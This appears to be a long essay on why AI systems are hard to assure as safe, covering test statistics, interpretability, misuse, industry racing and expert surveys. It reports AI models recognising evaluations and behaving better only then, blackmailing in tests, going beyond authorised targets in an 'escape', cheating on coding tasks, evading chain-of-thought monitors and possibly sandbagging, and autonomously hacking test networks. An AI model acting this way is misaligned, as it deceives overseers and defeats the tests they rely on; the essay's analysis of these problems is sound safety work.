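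Parnas was one of nine scientists whom the project's office had asked, at $1,000 a day, to advise on the computing, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He had no objection to military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. His objections were technical:

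- Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. They therefore had no specification they could trust.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
- The war would end before anyone could correct the program. Other military software became reliable only through such corrections, and the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to make them.
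- Mathematical proof could not replace testing. The programs Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and a proof would be no help if the specification was wrong.

Parnas also considered whether AI could help. Researchers at the time built many AI programs from rules of thumb, adding a rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not cover. He trusted such programs even less than ordinary software, because their behaviour was hard to predict and "one never knows when the program will fail". Modern networks work quite differently, but developers still often deal with a failure by training on more examples of the kind that caused it.

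Some people thought Parnas had given up too soon. They argued that the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. In December the panel's remaining members published the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They concluded that the technology of the next several years could produce the software, provided that designers planned it together with the weapons instead of adding it afterwards.

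The group conceded that a full-scale test was impossible short of war. But the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, which people trusted because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many would hit in a real attack. The group therefore proposed a defence made of loosely coordinated parts, so that tests of a few parts would show how the whole would perform. In some cases, tight coordination would have improved performance by only about 20 percent. The group also recommended extensive simulation, and feeding simulated attacks into the system once it was in place.

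The two sides were partly judging different systems. Parnas took Reagan's stated goal literally and wanted extremely high confidence that the defence would work when needed. The Eastport group expected early versions only to make a Soviet planner less sure of success, which a defence can do even if it often misses. How much assurance a system needs, including an AI system, depends on what people rely on it for. An AI that controls a power grid needs stronger evidence than a chatbot that suggests recipes.

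Loose coordination was a good defense against faults that spread from one part to another, but a weaker one against faults that all the parts share. If every satellite runs the same program, a decoy that fools one may fool them all. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the system, so no test or war settled the argument.

### What a perfect test record proves

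How much testing would be enough has a fairly exact answer in the simplest case. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes N trials in a row is

(1 − p)^N.

If the system does pass all N, a tester can reject any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so pN is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

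3/N.

After 100 trials without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Even one in a million may be too high, because a service that carries out 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate.

AI developers have one advantage over bridge builders because they can run thousands of copies of a system at once. If each trial takes an hour, 10,000 copies can finish three million trials in less than two weeks. Somebody must then decide whether the system failed in each trial. That is easy if the agent deleted the wrong file, but much harder if it wrote a program with a subtle security flaw.

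The trials must also be independent. A thousand rewordings of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a single trial, since the model is likely to respond to them all in the same way. The Eastport group's reasoning about missiles does not apply to copies of a model, because all the copies have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If a trick works on one copy, an attacker can use it on the rest.

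The most serious problem arises when the tests differ from actual use. Suppose that 1 percent of real tasks are of a kind that the testers never thought of, and that the system fails in a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. It could pass three million tests of the familiar kinds and still fail a thousand times as often as the bound suggests. More tests of the same sort would lower the calculated bound without making the system any safer.

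### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bridge, a machine that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Volkswagen, for instance, sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

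Models' ability to recognise tests became a prominent concern in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the newsletter Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model remarked on being tested or refused to continue in about 13 percent of cases, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic's researchers then found patterns of activity inside the network associated with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness did not fully explain its good results. Anthropic suspected a harmless cause, that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient, but could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured. Claude Opus 4 had shown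 a similar pattern, resorting to blackmail far less often when it stated that it was being tested.

The effect on the statistics is easy to work out. Suppose a model recognises a fraction d of the tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise fails at its true rate p. Testers then observe failures at the rate (1 − d)p, and the upper bound on the true rate becomes

3/(N(1 − d)).

If the model recognises 90 percent of the tests, three million trials without a failure show only that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves in use. Testers do not know what share of the tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

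OpenAI met this problem after the escape of July 2026, when it built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half the runs. The improvement may be real, but a score of zero is weak evidence for it if the model can recognise the test. OpenAI accepts the general point. Its revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and test results, says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

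OpenAI's system card of November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz suspects that it may have deliberately underperformed in some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, because outside evaluators got conflicting results. Those results could have other explanations, such as differences between the evaluators' tests.

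Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of programming task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

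### Looking inside the network

If tests cannot settle the matter, researchers might instead examine how the system works. This is difficult because developers cannot yet fully explain how a trained network produces its behaviour, a problem called opacity. They can see every weight and record every calculation, but they do not know what most of it means. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Stuart Russell once asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed goals of its own. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* attributes this opacity to developers growing networks like plants rather than building them like bridges, and a papal encyclical likewise calls AI "cultivated".

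Interpretability researchers try to explain what the parts of a network do. They first hoped that each neuron, or calculating unit, would stand for one concept. But one neuron in an early image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread".

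From 2023, researchers trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these combinations into single concepts. Early results raised hopes, but later work was disappointing. Different teams made different maps of the concepts in the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

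### The neurons of 2026

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation in terms of neurons can require about as few active parts as describing it with a sparse autoencoder.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much bolder argument in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can already understand most neurons, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model. He looked again at the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. He thinks a neuron usually represents one main idea and develops related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to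 detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's preliminary figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that roughly 90 percent of these outputs have one main job, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Mowshowitz warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different models, and the comparison also depends on how broadly a "main job" is defined. *Neurons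 as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reported in November that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a model from Meta fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" in both cases, which is what the two subjects have in common. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

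Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether this is useful for safety. Neurons the researchers selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. When the researchers used neurons to examine methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on such a method, and tested only whether the model answered dangerous questions, could wrongly conclude that the danger was gone.

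### Readable parts and an unpredictable whole

None of this yet lets an inspector certify a model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Nanda called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture". He also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that detects pointed objects might play a quite different role when it fires together with one that detects socks.

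The unexplained share of neurons matters for the same reason. If 2 percent of the neurons in a million-neuron network are unexplained, that leaves 20,000, and an inspector looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour cannot assume that none of them contributes to it. Cammarata suspects that understanding an entire network may be easier than finding one particular thing in it, such as deception. If he is right, much of the safety benefit would come only when the work is nearly finished.

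Ordinary software shows that people can understand each part of a system without being able to assure that the whole works. A programmer can read every line of a program, and its author usually knows what each line is for. In 1985, Parnas still thought large programs untrustworthy, because surprises come from the way their components interact, and people cannot keep track of all the combinations. If AI developers had a complete dictionary of what a model's neurons do, they would be in roughly the same position as those programmers. This would be great progress, but they would still need a specification and representative tests.

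Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning about them in its chain of thought, so people who read only that text may miss more. Monitors that look at the network's internal activity might catch some of what those readers miss, and they can be useful well before anyone understands the whole network.

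### Machines that people used before they understood them

Some people reply that engineers have never waited for full understanding. Hyperdimensional gives the example of steam engines, which people used long before scientists explained them, and the effort to explain them led to thermodynamics. The first aeroplanes flew before anyone had a complete theory of flight. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it works.

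These examples refute the demand that developers explain a network completely before anyone may use it. But representative tests are still necessary, and they matter more when there is no explanation. If trials show what a drug does in patients like those who will take it, regulators can approve it without knowing how it works. Leaving such patients out of the tests can lead to terrible harm. Thousands of children were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative that nobody had properly tested in pregnant women.

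Medical researchers face a problem similar to evaluation awareness, since patients who know they are receiving a treatment may report feeling better. Researchers deal with this by not telling patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. The equivalent for AI would be a test that a model cannot tell from real work, which becomes harder to build as models get better at spotting the difference.

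### Finding the faults in use

Another reply is that software companies have always found faults by releasing their products. Parnas agreed that most software becomes reliable this way. Companies release a program when the rate at which they find new errors has fallen to a level managers accept, and users learn to work around the remaining errors. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that this approach can be the fastest way to solve problems, and that people find it very hard to anticipate consequences.

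Testing in use also has a statistical advantage, because no other test exactly matches the conditions of actual use. A popular chatbot can complete three million conversations in a few hours. For everyday tasks where failures are small and visible, those conversations are better evidence than a laboratory could supply, and holding such a product to the safety standard of a nuclear reactor would be unreasonable.

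The method works less well for dangerous or hidden failures. Users notice when a program crashes, but may never notice that an agent gave them a misleading account of its work. Developers cannot look for a faulty line of code in a network, so they usually retrain the model, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. Evidence from the use of one version therefore does not automatically apply to the next. Parnas wrote that even minor changes to the software of a military aircraft required extensive tests on the ground and then in flight. By contrast, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced that model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

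Testing a system in use does not help if its failure cannot be undone. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that with AI there may be only "one shot at getting something right". His claim concerns some future systems, but the case for assurance does not depend on it. A faulty agent in a hospital or a power grid could kill people without threatening anyone's control over AI, and engineers already demand evidence that other equipment in those places is safe before it is used.

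## Misuse, competition and concentrated power

An AI system that passes every test engineers can devise could still do great harm if its users want it to. Many researchers therefore worry about the people who build and use AI as well as the systems themselves. Criminals might use AI to hurt far more people than they could alone, a danger researchers call misuse. Companies that fear falling behind might cut corners on safety. A small group might also use obedient AI systems to dominate everyone else. Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse.

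### Weapons that need skill but no rare material

Since the early 2000s the British astrophysicist Martin Rees has contrasted nuclear weapons with biological and computer attacks. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and concentrating that isotope takes large industrial plants, which inspectors and satellites can look for. Governments can therefore slow the spread of bombs by guarding the material, even though the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades.

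Making a pathogen or malicious software requires no such plant, and the equipment has many legitimate uses, but most people lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited trained scientists, yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed. If AI supplied the missing skill, it would bring about what Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

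As a rough calculation, suppose that one person in a million would like to kill on a huge scale, and that 30,000 people know how. If skill and malice are unrelated, the chance that anyone has both is only about 3 percent. If AI gave the same skill to 30 million people, about 30 of them would have both.

AI could teach skills that books and websites do not. Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory information and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. An AI model may be able to help, and may also supply practical knowledge that people normally pick up from colleagues. In December 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been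 beyond them. Making a weapon requires much more than succeeding at a laboratory exercise.

### Pathogens copy themselves, but vaccines do not

Many researchers worry most about biological attacks because a pathogen spreads without further help from the attacker. If each infected person infects three others over five days, a single case leads to about 59,000 (3¹⁰) new cases in the tenth round of infection, after 50 days, and more than 14 million (3¹⁵) in the fifteenth, after 75 days. A real epidemic would slow down as people stayed at home or became immune, but it could infect many people first.

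People have to design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. US regulators authorised it in December, and most of the world waited longer. AI can do little to shorten a design stage that already takes days, so to get vaccines to people much sooner it would have to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery. Defenders can also prepare in other ways, such as by stockpiling masks and improving ventilation, which work against many airborne diseases.

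The evidence of biological misuse is ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen.

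### Cyberattacks in 2026

There is much more evidence about computer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, and on 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest one without human help. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

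GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Although twelve trials would be far too few to show that a system is safe, they are enough to show that it is dangerous, because an attacker who fails can try again. By the reasoning behind the 3/N rule, 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Even at that rate, an attacker who made two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time.

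However, the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

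Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases of actual misuse to AISI's measurements of what models can do. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud through fake dating apps and espionage against European governments. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

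In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that how well users organised the AI's work separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer did. The company's evidence is limited because it chose its most notable cases for the September report and can only estimate what the same people would have managed without Claude. But only one case in that report involved its most capable models, and that case did not involve a cyberattack, so attackers were already getting this much help from weaker models.

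### Where defenders gain more

Defenders can use AI too, and in software this is a strong objection to the misuse argument. A company can check its own program with the same model an attacker would use, find the same flaws and fix them. It can then send the fixes to millions of computers at almost no cost. If the company gets the model first, attackers may find few flaws left.

Defenders often get the best models first because the leading American companies keep their weights secret. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

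But a fix protects only those who install it. Haigh advised organisations to install fixes within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they cannot fix. A hospital that depends on old equipment may be unable to do either. Attackers can also adapt quickly. One espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to alter its tools whenever security products detected them. Defenders therefore gain most from AI when one company can repair everybody's software, and least when millions of people must each act, as in a vaccination campaign.

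### A race that neither company wants

Even without criminals, companies might build dangerous systems because each fears that a rival will get ahead. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. If they make the same choice, they share the market and earn 6 each. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. Each company that races also adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each company 100, which lowers each one's average result by 2. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

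| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. Neither has to be unusually greedy or careless for this to happen.

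Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, thinks many of his former colleagues feel that their companies are "trapped in a race", according to a post quoted by the Associated Press. They believe that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week over the same race. Tegmark told CBS News that if governments allow a completely unfettered race to build superintelligent robots, the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%".

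### What would change the companies' choice

The companies may stop racing if they think disaster is more likely. If each racing company adds a 5 percent chance of disaster instead of 2 percent, A gets 5 by racing while B slows down, but 6 by slowing down too. Slowing down is also better for A if B races. Above 4 percent, both companies slow down without an agreement, but only if both believe the danger is that large. If A estimates 5 percent and B estimates 2 percent, A slows down and B races, so the less worried company sets the pace. The table also includes only the companies' own losses, although most victims of a disaster would be outsiders.

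Verification helps if cheating is punished. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, and inspectors catch a company that cheats with probability q and impose a penalty F. Cheating then brings 8 − qF on average, which is less than the 6 from keeping the agreement if qF is more than 2. With an even chance of getting caught, any penalty above 4 is enough.

Repeated dealings can replace the penalty. Suppose A slows down for as long as B does, but races forever once B cheats. B then gets 8 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. If the chance of another round is always δ (delta), B does better to keep the agreement when

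6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least one third. This works only if A can find out what B did. It also fails if one round of cheating can win the whole race. A company that expects an intelligence explosion to give the winner a permanent lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

### The race as a reason to build first

Other people conclude from the race that responsible developers should try to stay ahead. In the table, a company that slows down alone gets 1, the worst result. Dario Amodei of Anthropic applies similar reasoning to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies overtake American ones with the help of American chips, and authoritarian governments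 then shape the rules and use the best models for automated repression.

Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors copy its methods. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. He considers those practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the example does more harm than good.

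In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Without that control, building AI first would not protect people from a rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power, a lead large enough that it could spend some time on safety.

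### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones to come. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On 12 September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, though not to halt training.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI escape. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly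 reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They would need the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
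- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Evaluators would provide the verification that the two companies in the table lack, and the other steps would bring more players into the agreement. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

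Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. The two countries thus face much the same choice as the two companies, but no regulator can punish them for cheating. The Toda Peace Institute proposes that the United Nations develop verification methods based on decades of arms control, which had to work between countries that did not trust each other.

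Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, predicts that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the new rules.

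A company might well ask for the same agreement whether it fears the race or wants to protect its lead. Its request is more convincing if the company also accepts rules that work against its own interests. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the proposals in Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Amodei now thinks self-regulation is not enough, and wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

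Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is a sacrifice for the company, but a much smaller one than slowing down for the year or two that Amodei thinks would help.

### Obedient machines in few hands

If developers use the extra time well, they may learn to build machines that do exactly what their owners want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, warned in a post quoted by CBS News that the companies would then have produced the most intense concentration of power in history, with superintelligences obedient to "a tiny handful of people". Six of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised the same fear.

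Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and their coup collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Officials can also resist by leaking documents, and workers by striking. If perfectly obedient machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need those people's cooperation. Better alignment with the owner's wishes would increase this danger, because the machines would be less likely to refuse orders.

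Quartz quotes Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have institutions mature enough to use it. According to The Decoder, he proposed banning domestic use of autonomous weapons and closing a loophole that lets governments buy personal data for mass surveillance. AI short of superintelligence can already aid surveillance, and the operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 included systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

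Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". He argues that AI will come between people and nearly all the information they receive. If most people get their news and advice from a few companies' assistants, those companies can influence what people believe by changing how the assistants answer.

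LeCun's argument depends on people having few assistants to choose from, but it does not require superintelligence, so it could be right even if Kokotajlo's forecasts are wrong. LeCun has long favoured open models because universities, small companies and other countries can adapt them to their own languages and values, giving people more choice.

### Remedies that conflict

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company or government can easily withdraw the model or control how everyone uses it. This protects against concentrated power but also helps criminals. The Decoder explains that monitoring and limits on users do not reliably carry over to open models, because these safeguards depend on controlling access. Confining powerful AI to a few approved developers would make the safeguards easier to keep, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it would concentrate power.

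| Remedy | Misuse | Competition | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Worse, because users can remove safeguards | Mixed, because rivals catch up sooner | Better |
| Approve only a few developers | Better, if they keep their weights secure | Better, because fewer companies have to agree | Worse |
| Let rivals agree to slow down | Better, because defenders gain time | Better | Worse, if the rules shut out newcomers |
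| Put outside evaluators in companies | Better | Better, if cheating has a price | Better, if the evaluators are independent |

Developers might avoid the conflict by leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open model from the start. This may be difficult for knowledge of cyberattacks, because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which customers want.

Filtering may work better for narrower subjects. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open models for protein research was effective and selective, but that the protection might not survive further training by users.

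Another compromise is to keep each new model closed for some months before publishing its weights. In software, this gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same tool. The delay helps much less in biology, where a few months is too short to develop, test and deliver vaccines. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

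## How many researchers agree, and whether they mean what they say

A government choosing between these remedies would want to know how many researchers think the dangers are real, and whether those who warn of them in public are sincere. In a large survey from December 2024, about half the researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 percent or more, but they disagreed widely about the odds and about whether to slow down. Sincerity is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from people who gave up money to speak out and from what company leaders said before they had companies.

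### The mood in 2015 and 2016

In 2015, AI researchers often told journalists that the danger was imaginary. That January, Erik Sofge reported in *Popular Science* that people who built AI systems were not worried about superintelligence arriving unnoticed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. LeCun's interview about machines having no reason to resist being switched off was also from 2015.

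Journalists choose whom they interview, so these remarks don't show how common the mood was. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the first well-known attempt to measure opinion, a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, the 170 people who replied saw about a one in three chance that machines as capable as people would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

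Oren Etzioni criticized the survey's sample in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. About two thirds of the replies came from participants at two small conferences, on the philosophy of AI and on human-level AI, and only 29 came from the field's most cited authors. Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. He concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

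Etzioni had the better sample, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 30 years may still want to start preparing now, so the answers didn't support his conclusion.

### Asking thousands of authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, has since led four surveys that ask about the danger directly. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered payment, sent reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In total, 2,778 people took part, about 15 percent of those contacted.

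Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version of the question had no time limit, another had a limit of 100 years, and a third covered only outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the other.

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they analysed 1,580 responses. On the version without a date, the median had risen from 5 to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of participants gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

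The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. If five people answer 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent, for example, the median is 10 and the mean is 18.2. The doubling of the median exaggerates how far opinion moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the middle answer from 5 to 10. The mean for the same question rose by only about two points, from 16.2 percent in 2023.

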